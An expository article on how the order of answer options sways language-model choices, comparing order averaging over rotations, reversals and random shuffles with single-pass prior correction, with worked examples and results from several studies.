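# Averaging language-model judgments over shuffled orders, and its cost compared with single-pass correction

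## How the order of options changes a model's judgment

A language model is a computer program that reads a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. People use these models to make choices as well as to write. For example, a model might answer a multiple-choice exam question, pick the better of two replies to a customer, or rank search results by relevance. Its choice should depend on what the items say, but often it also changes when the same items are listed in a different order, which is called order sensitivity.

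Order averaging tries to correct for a model's sensitivity to option order by asking the question in several orders, matching each output to the item it refers to, and combining the results. Each extra order requires another run of the model. Prior correction uses a single run and removes from its output a fixed estimate of how strongly the model favors each option letter. Whether prior correction can replace order averaging depends on what the sensitivity consists of, and a single exam question shows much of it.

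### One question in four orders

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an example from ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions. The question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. They gave the question to Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, a small open model, with the options in four different orders, moving the last option to the top each time.

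| Order | A | B | C | D | Letter chosen | Content chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heat | light | solar | electrical | A | heat |
| 2 | electrical | heat | light | solar | A | electrical |
| 3 | solar | electrical | heat | light | A | solar |
| 4 | light | solar | electrical | heat | A | light |

If a model sees the same question in four orders, with a different option labelled A each time, and always answers A, it has chosen four different options. A benchmark that used only the first order, in which A was the right answer, would mark the model correct.

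The probabilities are more informative than the letters alone. In orders 2 and 3, the model gives 0.56 to option A and 0.44 to heat; in order 4, it gives them 0.68 and 0.32. The other two options get almost nothing. "Electrical" therefore gets 0.56 at A but almost zero at B in the next order. The model gives substantial probability to heat wherever it appears, but it also has a strong bias towards A.

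Each row of the table took one pass, meaning one run of the model on one prompt, and the pass is the basic unit of cost for everything that follows. During a pass the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token that could come next. To read off an answer, the experimenter keeps the logits z of the four letters and turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p(A) = exp(z_A) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)]

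and likewise for B, C and D. Only differences between logits matter here, since adding the same amount to all four changes nothing. Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, read two small Qwen3 models this way, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and found that the four letters together drew 79% and 73% of the next-token probability. The readout ignores the rest.

The alternative is to let the model write its verdict and take the answer from the text. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, in models trained to follow instructions, first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent the answer the model goes on to write and lean more towards particular options than the written answers do. *Look at the Text* (2024) measured the gap on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Gemma-7B-Instruct scored 30.2% by its first-token probabilities and 50.8% by its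 written answers, but Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 53.2% and 53.6%. Those models are old now, but the choice of method still matters because prior correction works on letter probabilities, which a service that returns only text does not supply.

### Letters, slots and close calls

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, demonstrated the effect by moving every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter, then repeating this for each of the four letters. The model llama-30B scored 53.1% on the original benchmark, 68.2% with all correct answers at A, and 41.2% with all of them at D. The score for gpt-3.5-turbo was 67.2% on the original and ranged from 60.9% with all correct answers at D to 74.2% with all of them at C. With all of them at A, llama-30B outscored gpt-3.5-turbo by 68.2% to 65.3%, reversing their original ranking.

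Two measures summarise such a test. The placement range is the highest accuracy for any letter minus the lowest, which is 27.0 points for llama-30B and 13.3 for gpt-3.5-turbo. RStd, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, is the standard deviation of the accuracies across the letters. Calculated from the same accuracies, it is about 9.7 points for llama-30B and 4.8 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

A model that favours option A may prefer the token "A" or whichever option comes first. An ordinary prompt cannot separate these preferences, because A always comes first. To separate them, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the labels, so that the options might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom and a letter no longer indicated a position. If position had been the cause, accuracy should have become more even across letters, but the RStd of gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 5.1. They then removed the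 letters and had the model write out the option it chose, which lowered RStd to 1.0. They concluded that the preference for letter tokens is a primary cause of the bias and that the preference for position is real but irregular. Removing the letters left little bias in llama-13B and a good deal in llama-30B and falcon-40B, and it slightly increased the bias in two Llama-2 models on two of the three benchmarks.

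The evidence from removing the letters is weaker than it looks, because removing them also changed how the answer was read, from one token to a whole written option. *My Answer is C* suggests that written answers are less biased toward particular options. The shuffling test does not have this problem, although its odd-looking prompts lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy by 3.3 points.

A more recent paper, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), concludes instead that the bias is "positional first and token-dependent second". The experimenters gave three models the four options of Ukrainian legal exam questions but hid the question, and they placed the correct option in each slot in turn. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 picked the last slot 45% of the time and the first 8%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spread its choices almost evenly. When Cyrillic letters or digits replaced the Latin letters labelling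 the options, Sonnet still picked the first slot 9% to 10% of the time, but its rate for the last slot ranged from 31% to 48%.

Neither result settles the matter. Digits and Cyrillic letters also run in a fixed sequence, so a preference for the last label of any familiar series would remain after the swap. Zheng and colleagues had already replaced A to D with 1 to 4, found no marked fall in RStd, and taken this as evidence that the letter tokens cause the bias. Hiding the question also gives a model little else on which to base its answer, which probably enlarges any fixed preference it has. The distinction matters less for the remedies, because as long as A comes first and D last, the effects of letter and position combine into one preference per letter, the letter prior, which a single estimate can cover.

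Worked examples in the prompt can also bias a model toward one answer letter. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built a thousand questions from random words, with random options and a randomly chosen "correct" answer, so an unbiased model should score 25%. They put five solved examples before each question, and when they moved the correct answers to one letter, they moved those in the examples too. Some models then scored above 95% by following the pattern, and no model averaged below 40%. Replacing the letters with identical dashes and matching the model's full-text answer to the nearest option brought several models close to chance. On real benchmarks, the same change cut the variance of accuracy across orders to about a third, with a small loss of accuracy. Part of what looks like a model's fixed preference may therefore come from the prompt.

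A bias toward one letter is not enough on its own to change an answer. Suppose that being listed as A adds 0.5 to an option's logit, and that two options would score 2.0 and 1.2 on their content. The better option wins in every order, because its lead of 0.8 is larger than the 0.5 the letter adds. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.7, the weaker option wins whenever it is listed as A. Reordering can also have small, irregular effects that favour no particular letter and that no fixed estimate could remove, and these can change the answer when the options are close. Uncertainty between the leading options is therefore a separate source of order sensitivity. Ok and colleagues found that changed answers are concentrated on questions where the top two options have similar probabilities.

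### The size of the effect in current models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the answer-moving test on all of MMLU (about 14,000 questions), with models from 1.7 billion parameters up to the largest commercial ones. The models in the table below ran without their "thinking" mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning before answering. The figures are placement ranges in percentage points. "Step by step" means the prompt asked for some reasoning before the answer.

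| Model | Direct answer | Direct, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much more robust to option order. The direct-answer column supports this only loosely. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen model has a wider range than the 32-billion one, and DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, only matches the 32-billion model. Reasoning before the answer narrows the range more consistently than model size does, though GPT-5.2 with five worked examples is an exception. With five examples and direct answers, the smallest model's range rose to 56.9 points, which is consistent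 with what Nowak and colleagues saw on nonsense questions.

Testing only in English can understate the effect of option order. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2's range was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's range was at most 3.4 points in all five languages tested.

Thinking mode shrinks the effect further. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 past questions from the American law school admission test, once in the printed order and once with the five options shuffled. GPT-5 scored 98.8% in the printed order and 98.7% after shuffling, and only five of its answers changed between right and wrong. Such changes affected 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for the six stronger models, and 30% and 25% for the two small models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters.

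The last two figures leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which hardly matters at 98% accuracy but matters a good deal at 57%. They also don't separate the effect of order from variation between repeated runs. When Ku put each question to the 7-billion-parameter model five times without reordering anything, it gave five identical answers on only 35% of them. Ku takes the near-equal gains and losses (158 questions against 150) as a sign of random rather than position-driven answers, but position bias could produce the same balance. If correct answers are spread about evenly over the letters, a shuffle moves roughly as many of them onto a favoured letter as off it. Ku's separate test of the letters chosen is better evidence of randomness, because it found no significant departure from an even spread.

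Ok and colleagues met the same difficulty when they gave three closed models 535 MMLU questions with the options in four orders, asking the first order twice. For GPT-6.1 Sol, two calls disagreed on 1.7% of questions when the order stayed the same and on 1.6% when it changed. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the order changed (21.0%) than when it stayed the same (16.8%). If a service's output varies from call to call, a changed answer is weak evidence of an order effect until someone has measured how often answers change when the order stays the same.

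Position bias is also difficult to detect when a model scores very highly. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, ran every possible order of the options on five MMLU subjects with four commercial models, 24,000 calls in all, and could detect position bias statistically only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, there are too few wrong answers to reveal a pattern, so Tamba advises against treating a missing signal as evidence that a model is unbiased. GPT-5's near-perfect stability on the law school test is reassuring for that test, but it does not establish how the model would behave on harder questions.

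### Two factors behind one bias score

Accuracy by letter needs an answer key. Two other measures need only the model's choices.

The flip rate is the share of questions for which the model's chosen content changes anywhere across the orders tested. The radiator question counts as a flip because the content changed, even though the letter stayed the same. Testing more orders can raise the flip rate but cannot lower it. Khan and colleagues tested eight orders on science, general-knowledge and sentence-completion questions, and 77% of questions flipped in the smaller Qwen3 model and 55% in the larger. The pairwise flip rate compares only two orders. For one order from the original sequence and one from its reverse, it was 42% in the smaller model and 28% in the larger. The two kinds of rate are not comparable, even when papers call both "flip rate".

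The positional skew measures how unevenly the changing answers are spread across the option letters. The calculation uses only the flipping questions, pooling their answers over all the orders to find the share that falls on each letter. The skew is the standard deviation of those shares, so an even spread gives zero. With four options, the maximum is 0.43, which occurs when all the flipping answers fall on one letter, such as A.

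Many published bias scores instead pool all the answers and measure how unevenly they are spread across the letters. Ok and colleagues showed that this pooled spread, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, equals the flip rate times the skew. The result requires balanced orders, in which each option appears equally often at each letter. The smallest balanced set is the rotation used for the radiator question, which uses K orders for K options and puts each option in each slot once.

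The proof is short. Consider a question whose answer does not flip. One of Khan and colleagues' questions asks what would be most useful at home in a power failure, and the smaller Qwen3 model chose the flashlights and batteries in all four rotations. That content stood at A, then D, then C, then B, so the four answers landed once on each letter. Every stable question behaves this way, right or wrong, and so contributes an even share of 1/K to each letter. Write F for the flip rate and g(r) for the share of the flipping questions' answers that falls on letter r. The share of all answers on letter r is then

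f(r) = (1 − F) · 1/K + F · g(r)

and subtracting 1/K from both sides leaves

f(r) − 1/K = F · (g(r) − 1/K).

Every letter's deviation from an even share is F times the corresponding deviation among the flipping questions. The standard deviation is the root of the mean squared deviation, so the factor F comes straight out:

pooled spread = flip rate × positional skew.

Two invented models show what the product conceals.

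| | Flip rate | Flipping answers on A / B / C / D | Skew | All answers on A / B / C / D | Pooled spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60% | 30 / 30 / 20 / 20% | 0.05 | 28 / 28 / 22 / 22% | 0.03 |
| Model Y | 15% | 45 / 45 / 5 / 5% | 0.20 | 28 / 28 / 22 / 22% | 0.03 |

Two models can have the same letter counts over a whole benchmark but respond differently when the options are reordered. Suppose that, out of a thousand questions, X changes its answer on 600, with only a mild skew towards particular letters, and Y changes its answer on 150, nearly always towards A or B. They call for different treatment, since prior correction acts mainly on the skew and order averaging mainly on the flip rate. Among the 41 open models and 12 benchmarks that Ok and colleagues examined, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on one benchmark and Llama-3.2-3B on another had almost the same pooled spread from opposite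 combinations of flip rate and skew.

The identity fails when the orders are unbalanced, because stable questions can then skew the letter counts. If a benchmark's key has more As than Ds, a model that answers every question correctly in the printed order will also produce more As than Ds. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues based RStd on accuracies rather than letter counts.

RStd and the placement range split in a similar way when the orders are balanced. Let S be the share of questions the model gets right in every order, and h(j) its accuracy on flipping questions when the correct answer is at letter j. Accuracy at letter j is then S + F · h(j). Since S is the same for every letter, RStd equals F times the standard deviation of h, and the placement range equals F times the gap between the largest and smallest h. With two options, as when a model compares two responses, h and g are the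 same. With more options, they can differ. Suppose a model answered the radiator question with heat, light, heat, light over the four rotations, so that its answers fell on A, C, C and A. Since heat is correct, the model would be right whenever heat was at A or C and wrong otherwise, which is the largest placement effect one question can have. If the correct answer were solar instead, the same answers would have the same flip and skew, but the model would be wrong in every order, so there would be no placement effect.

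Ok and colleagues found that, across their models and benchmarks, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). The skew correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.33) and instead followed how uneven the letter prior was.

### Stable answers can be wrong

A low flip rate correlates with higher accuracy, but it is only a limited sign of quality. Over a set of orders, each question is either stable and correct, stable and wrong (the model gives the same wrong answer in every order tested), or flipping. The flip rate does not separate the first two groups.

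When a model's answer to a question flips, at least one of its K answers is wrong, so the share of wrong answers overall is at least F/K, where F is the flip rate. This explains Tamba's ceiling, because a model that is right 98.8% of the time on five-option questions cannot flip on more than 6% of them under rotation. The flip rate alone, however, barely constrains accuracy. With four options, a flip rate of 15% is compatible with any accuracy from zero to 96%.

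A simple program can also make a model's judgments stable without making them less biased. If it sorted the options alphabetically before every pass, the model would receive the same prompt whatever order the options arrived in. Its flip rate would fall to zero, but its letter prior would still determine its answers to close questions.

Some errors remain when a model answers the same question repeatedly, as they do when the options are reordered. In Ku's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 missed about 30 of the 1,037 questions on its first attempt. A majority vote over five attempts corrected nine of those errors but changed two correct answers to wrong ones. For GPT-5, the vote corrected 18 of about 28 errors and left about ten. The 18 corrections are hard to reconcile with Ku's statement that a missed question typically drew the same wrong answer all five times.

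A stable, correct answer also does not prove that the model worked it out from the question. In the legal experiment, GPT-5.6 was not shown the question but still chose the correct option about half the time, twice the rate of chance, regardless of the option's position. Something in the wording of the options indicated the correct answer, and reordering them would not have revealed this.

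## Averaging one question over several orders

Order averaging takes a question through five steps:

1. Choose a set of orders for the K options.
2. Run the model once on each order and record the probability of each letter.
3. Replace each letter with the option it labelled in that order.
4. Combine each option's probabilities across the orders.
5. Pick the option with the highest combined value.

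Without step 3, averaging the probabilities of A over the four orders of the radiator question would measure only the model's preference for A.

In the version that Zheng and colleagues describe, the combined value is a plain average. Let S be a set of m orders, and let p_π(i) be the probability the model gives to option i when the options stand in order π. Then

P(i) = (1/m) · Σ p_π(i), summed over every order π in S.

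If S contains all K! orders, the result cannot depend on how the user listed the options, as Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, point out, since every listing leads to the same K! prompts. The price is 24 passes for four options, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. The usual substitute is a rotation, which takes K passes:

P(i) = (1/K) · [p_0(i) + p_1(i) + … + p_{K−1}(i)]

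Here p_t(i) is the probability of option i after t steps of the rotation. Rotating the user's list leaves the K prompts and their average unchanged, but reversing a list of more than two options changes the prompts and may change the answer. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) also uses smaller or less regular sets of orders, such as the original and its reversal, or a few random orders.

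For the radiator question, heat had probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 in the last three orders, which add 0.30 to its four-order average. Those orders add about 0.14 each for electrical and solar, and 0.17 for light. Heat also had the highest probability in the first order, so it has the highest average, although the model chose it in only one of the four orders.

### Why a slot preference cancels

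Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, show exactly when a rotation removes a slot preference. AnyJev is their method for reading a choice among fixed options from a language model's letter probabilities. Suppose that option i, standing in slot j, gets the logit c_i + b_j, where c_i depends only on the content and b_j only on the slot. In rotation t, the logarithm of its probability is

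log p_t(i) = c_i + b_{j(t,i)} − log Z_t

where j(t,i) is the slot that option i occupies in that rotation, and Z_t is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. Over the K rotations, option i visits every slot once, so the average is

(1/K) · Σ log p_t(i) = c_i + (b_1 + … + b_K)/K − (1/K) · Σ log Z_t.

The last two terms are the same for every option, so they cancel when the averages are turned back into probabilities. The resulting probabilities are exactly those the model would have produced from the content scores alone.

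For example, suppose a question has two options, X with a content score of 0.4 and Y with a content score of 0, and the first slot adds 1.0 to the score of whichever option is in it.

| Order | Score of X | Score of Y | X's lead | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Y first | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Average of the leads | | | 0.4 | 0.60 |

X's lead over Y is its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of X's probability to Y's. The model picks whichever option comes first, so a single pass can't show which option it would pick on content alone. Averaged over both orders, the log-odds favour X by 0.4, which is the difference due to content.

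The proof holds for a slot preference of any size. It also applies to each question separately, so the values b_1 to b_K could differ for every question in a benchmark and still cancel. A correction that estimates one fixed preference and applies it to every question cannot guarantee cancellation when the preference varies between questions.

Averaging the probabilities instead of their logarithms gives X 0.58 rather than 0.60, so the arithmetic mean is slightly off under this assumption. It is exact if slot j instead adds a fixed amount δ_j to the probability of whatever option is there. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption when measuring how models revise their beliefs as evidence arrives. The probabilities in any single order sum to one with or without these offsets, so the offsets must sum to zero. Each option receives every offset once over a rotation,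 so its average is its probability without the bias. The same passes also measure the bias, since the average probability that falls on slot j is 1/K + δ_j.

The two assumptions are rarely both approximately true. A fixed offset in probability cannot hold near the ends of the scale, since an option at 0.95 cannot rise by another 0.20. Logits are unbounded, so c + b is the more natural description of a strong preference.

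### Probabilities, logarithms or votes

With two options and scores of the form c + b, both kinds of average always give the same winner, but with three options the winners can differ, even when the slot preference is perfectly regular. Suppose the slots add 4, 2 and 0 to the score, Q's content score is 0.2 higher than P's, and a third option, R, is so poor that it gets almost no probability.

| Order | Slot bonus of P | Slot bonus of Q | P's lead over Q | Probability of P |
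|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 4 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| R, P, Q | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Q, R, P | 0 | 4 | −4.2 | 0.01 |

The average lead is −0.2, which correctly favours Q. The average probability of P is 0.58, which favours P, because P is slightly ahead in two of the three orders and the near-zero probability in the third can lower the average only by a limited amount. A majority vote also picks P, by two to one.

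Averaging logarithms has the opposite weakness, because one extreme value can outweigh all the others. Suppose one option gets a probability of 0.9 in three orders and 0.0001 in a fourth, and a single rival gets the rest. The first option's average probability is 0.68, but the rival has the higher average logarithm. The other orders balance the extreme value if it comes from a regular slot preference, but it decides the answer if it comes from a quirk of that one prompt.

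Voting needs only the chosen option from each pass, so it works with a service that returns text and no probabilities. But it ignores how close the options were in each pass. On the radiator question, heat, electrical, solar and light get one vote each. Khan and colleagues break such ties by average probability.

Khan and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between the three rules. They compared them most closely on their two Qwen3 models with weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory. With four orders, averaging logarithms was 0.5 and 0.2 points more accurate than voting on the two models, and 0.1 and 0.0 points more accurate than averaging probabilities, all within sampling error. The rules differed more in stability, which they tested by making one decision from the four rotations of the original list and another from the four rotations of its reversal. For the smaller model,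 the two decisions disagreed on 32.7% of questions after voting, 31.0% after averaging probabilities and 27.1% after averaging logarithms. Averaging logarithms gave the lowest disagreement rate in all eight combinations of model and precision in which the model still performed above chance.

*Judged in Company* (2026) finds a larger disadvantage to voting in a related setting, where a model scores several items in one prompt and each verdict depends on whether a score passes a threshold. Setting aside the effect of which items share the prompt, it calculates that voting over five shuffles would leave 54% to 58% of the changed verdicts, while using the mean score would leave 46% to 49%. With nine shuffles, the figures are 42% to 45% for voting and 34% to 37% for the mean. There is therefore little reason to vote when probabilities or scores are available.

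The choice between the two averages is less clear. Liu and colleagues compared a plain average over a rotation with AnyJev's average of logarithms on five benchmarks. Accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points. Stability was almost identical on four benchmarks, but much worse with the logarithms on MASSIVE, a collection of spoken requests to sort into 60 types. However, their version of AnyJev also divided each pass by an estimated slot preference, which on MASSIVE was estimated from only 200 questions, so the logarithms may not be the cause.

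### What four orders gained

Khan and colleagues measured the benefit of each additional order at full precision, with 16-bit weights. They gave each model 300 questions from each of four benchmarks, 1,200 in total, and averaged the letter probabilities over one to four rotations. ARC-Challenge contains harder science questions than ARC-Easy, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

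| Benchmark | 0.6B, one order | 0.6B, four orders | 1.7B, one order | 1.7B, four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 65.0 | 74.2 | 85.4 | 87.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.1 | 57.5 | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| MMLU | 39.8 | 42.3 | 53.9 | 58.5 |
| HellaSwag | 41.9 | 45.0 | 56.8 | 64.2 |
| All four | 49.4 | 54.8 | 67.4 | 71.2 |

Most of the gain came from the second order, which added 3.5 points for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger. The third and fourth orders together added about two points for the smaller model and less than one for the larger. With 300 questions per benchmark, the results in each row are imprecise, but scores rise in every row.

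The gain depends on how strongly the model prefers particular slots and on whether its judgments contain any information about the correct answer. At 4 bits, the smaller model put 78% of its answers at A, and averaging over four orders raised its accuracy by 12.6 points instead of 5.3. At 3 bits, its accuracy was 25.4%, no better than guessing, and averaging over four orders raised it only to 26.0%.

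These models are very small, but larger recent ones gain too. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, used six-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Going from one pass to a six-order rotation raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 64.0% to 68.9% and Gemma-4-31B's from 69.8% to 75.6%. Both models gave a letter immediately, without reasoning first. Reasoning before answering already reduces order sensitivity, so models that do it probably have less to gain.

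Averaging can also make answers much more stable while barely changing accuracy. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B into a decision model, which returns a probability for each option directly, with correct answers spread evenly across the option positions in its training data. Over seven benchmarks, averaging eight random orders raised its accuracy only from 67.9% to 68.7%. The accuracy drop, which is average accuracy minus the share of questions the model answers correctly in every option order, fell from 10.4 points with one pass to 7.0 with two, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight.

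Each doubling of the passes therefore removed about 30% of the remaining drop, which is roughly the rate expected if the orders are random. The expected squared distance between their average and the average over all orders is then inversely proportional to the number of orders, so the typical distance is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Doubling the passes cuts the typical distance by 29%, and halving the distance takes four times as many passes.

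### Confidence after averaging

Models are often overconfident in a single pass. At full precision, Khan and colleagues' smaller model gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.68 but was right only 49% of the time. They summarised such gaps with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped answers by confidence, found the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged these differences, weighted by group size.

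| | 0.6B, one order | 0.6B, four orders | 1.7B, one order | 1.7B, four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Calibration error | 0.182 | 0.032 | 0.240 | 0.084 |

Most of the improvement came from lower confidence rather than higher accuracy. Averaging lowers confidence when a model favours different options in different orders, because no option then has a high average. Averaging did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one rose only from 0.69 to 0.72 for the smaller model and from 0.78 to 0.80 for the larger.

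This benefit seems to depend on averaging probabilities rather than logarithms. Suppose the first-slot bonus in the two-option example were 4.0 instead of 1.0. X would get a probability of 0.99 when shown first and 0.03 when shown second. The average of these is 0.51, close to complete uncertainty. Averaging the log-odds would still give X a probability of 0.60. Averaging logarithms restores the confidence implied by the content scores, so any overconfidence about content remains.

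Zhang and colleagues' results fit this account. They averaged logarithms over rotations on 213 public test decisions with two to six options each, and the calibration error of Qwen3-1.7B fell only from 0.395 to 0.380. The other seven models also changed little. Fitting a temperature, a single number that scales all the logits, on examples with known answers reduced Qwen3-1.7B's error to 0.105. The combination rule probably explains the contrast with Khan and colleagues' results, but the two studies also used different questions and prompts. Someone who wants usable confidence values without labelled examples has a reason to average probabilities, even though averaging logarithms cancels a slot preference more exactly.

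### What averaging leaves behind

If every logit were the sum of a content term and a slot term, reversing the list would not change the log-probabilities averaged over a rotation. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having models sort customers' messages to a bank into 20 types, assign posts to 20 online discussion groups, and judge whether a text contains an attempt to hijack a model's instructions. The figures are averages over eleven models for the two 20-option tasks and eight for the two-option task.

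| Task | Options | Accuracy, one pass | Accuracy, full rotation | Changed by reversal, one pass | Changed by reversal, full rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank messages | 20 | 66.5% | 73.7% | 32.8% | 13.8% |
| Discussion groups | 20 | 60.9% | 66.8% | 33.4% | 18.3% |
| Hijacking attempts | 2 | 72.0% | 73.3% | 18.0% | 0% |

The last row is zero because two options have only two orders, and a rotation includes both. With 20 options, about one answer in seven, or nearly one in five, still depended on the direction of the list after 20 passes per question. This dependence is direct evidence that content plus slot is only an approximation.

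The averages combine models that differ widely. SmolLM2-1.7B changed 87% of its answers on the bank messages when the list was reversed, and a full rotation cut this to 26% and raised its accuracy from 41% to 67%. For Qwen3-32B, the share of changed answers fell from 21% to 8% and accuracy rose from 72% to 78%.

Several kinds of effect could survive averaging. A language model reads from left to right, so it processes each option in light of those before it. An option may look better after a weak option than after a strong one. A slot may also help some options more than others. For example, a vague option such as "none of the above" may gain more than the rest from being last. In each case the bonus depends on which option is in the slot or which options surround it, so there is no fixed b_j to cancel. Rotation is poorly suited to removing effects between neighbours, because most options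 keep the same neighbours throughout.

Zhang and colleagues proposed sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them, but did not test this. As with a single pass, sorting would make the answers consistent without removing the underlying bias, which here includes the effects of neighbouring options.

Averaging can also be less accurate than the best single order. Zhang and colleagues scored each rotation separately in four combinations of model and task. The full average was 0.3 to 2.3 points less accurate than the best rotation and 3.5 to 9.3 points more accurate than the worst. The best rotation's score is partly due to luck, since it is the highest of 18 or 20 measured scores. Because nobody can identify the best rotation without labelled questions, the practical benefit of averaging is that it protects against a bad order.

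Even the average over all orders can be wrong. Yuan and Yuan separate the two sources of error for averages of probabilities. Let μ be the list of option probabilities averaged over all K! orders, and let y be the correct answer written in the same form, with 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If the starting order is random, the expected squared error of an average P over a few orders is

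E‖P − y‖² = ‖μ − y‖² + Brier excess

where the Brier excess is the expected squared distance between P and μ. The formula has no cross term because P equals μ on average. Choosing more orders, or better ones, reduces the Brier excess and can bring it to zero, but the error of μ itself stays the same. On a stable-wrong question, the wrong option leads in every order tested, so it also wins any average of those orders, whether of probabilities or logarithms, and any vote.

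## Choosing which orders to average

Two sets of orders can require the same number of passes but leave very different amounts of order sensitivity. The Brier excess measures how far a set's average falls from the average over all orders. It is easiest to interpret as a share of the order variance, which is the Brier excess of a single pass in a random order. On six-option questions, Yuan and Yuan found that six random orders left 16.6% of Qwen3.8-27B's order variance, a six-order rotation left 13.5%, and six Williams orders left 5.2%.

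Random orders reduce every kind of order effect equally. If a user draws m different orders at random, the expected share left is

(K! − m) / [m · (K! − 1)]

which is slightly below 1/m for any model. A designed set does better than this if it balances whatever the model is sensitive to, and worse if it holds that thing fixed.

### An order and its reversal

The smallest designed set is an order and its reversal. With four options, reversal swaps the first slot with the last and the second with the third, so when the logarithms are averaged over the two passes, each item's average includes the mean of the bonuses for its two slots. Ok and colleagues used this to work out which letter preferences cancel.

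| Preference | Bonuses at A, B, C, D | Bonuses left after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Steady drift from A to D | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Alternating letters | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Outer letters over inner ones | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| A alone | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

Averaging an order with its reverse cancels a steady drift across positions, because an item loses in one order exactly what it gains in the other. It doesn't remove a preference for the outer letters, because an item in an outer slot stays in an outer slot when the order is reversed. A preference for A alone becomes a weaker preference for both A and D.

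Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding preferences of known shape to the logits they had recorded on MMLU. The drift and the alternating preference changed none of the averaged answers, but almost all of the outer-over-inner preference remained. Models' own preferences mix these shapes. On four-option benchmarks, an average of about half of a model's letter preference, measured by its standard deviation, remained after averaging with the reversed order.

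With K passes, a user could draw K/2 orders at random and run each one both as drawn and reversed. These random reversal pairs cancel every effect that changes sign when the list is reversed. They leave about 2/K of the other effects, which is 45% with four options and 33% with six. A rotation also takes K passes and cancels slot preferences of any shape, but it has a different weakness.

### A preference that survives rotation

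Let A, B and C now stand for the items themselves, regardless of the letters that label them, and suppose that a model's judgment depends on which of two items it reads first. Some of these effects are slot preferences. If A gains from coming before B and also from coming before C, it does better near the top of the list. The gains can also form what Yuan and Yuan call a precedence cycle, in which A gains from preceding B, B from preceding C, and C from preceding A. No set of slot bonuses can produce this cycle, because no item gains from being early in general.

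| Order | A before B | B before C | C before A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | yes | yes | no |
| BCA | no | yes | yes |
| CAB | yes | no | yes |
| CBA | no | no | yes |
| ACB | yes | no | no |
| BAC | no | yes | no |

The first three rows are rotations of ABC, and each meets two of the three conditions. Moving A from the front of ABC to the back loses "A before B" but gains "C before A", so the total stays at two. The last three rows are the reversals, and each meets only one condition. Each condition holds in three of the six orders.

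Suppose the model's probabilities, averaged over all six orders, are 0.40 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.15 for C. Suppose also that the cycle moves 0.10 from B to A in any order that meets two conditions, and 0.10 from A to B in any order that meets one. If the list arrives as ABC, all three rotations give A 0.50 and B 0.35. If it arrives as CBA, all three give A 0.30 and B 0.55. The top answer after averaging over rotations therefore depends on the direction of the original list, while averaging over all six orders puts B first either way.

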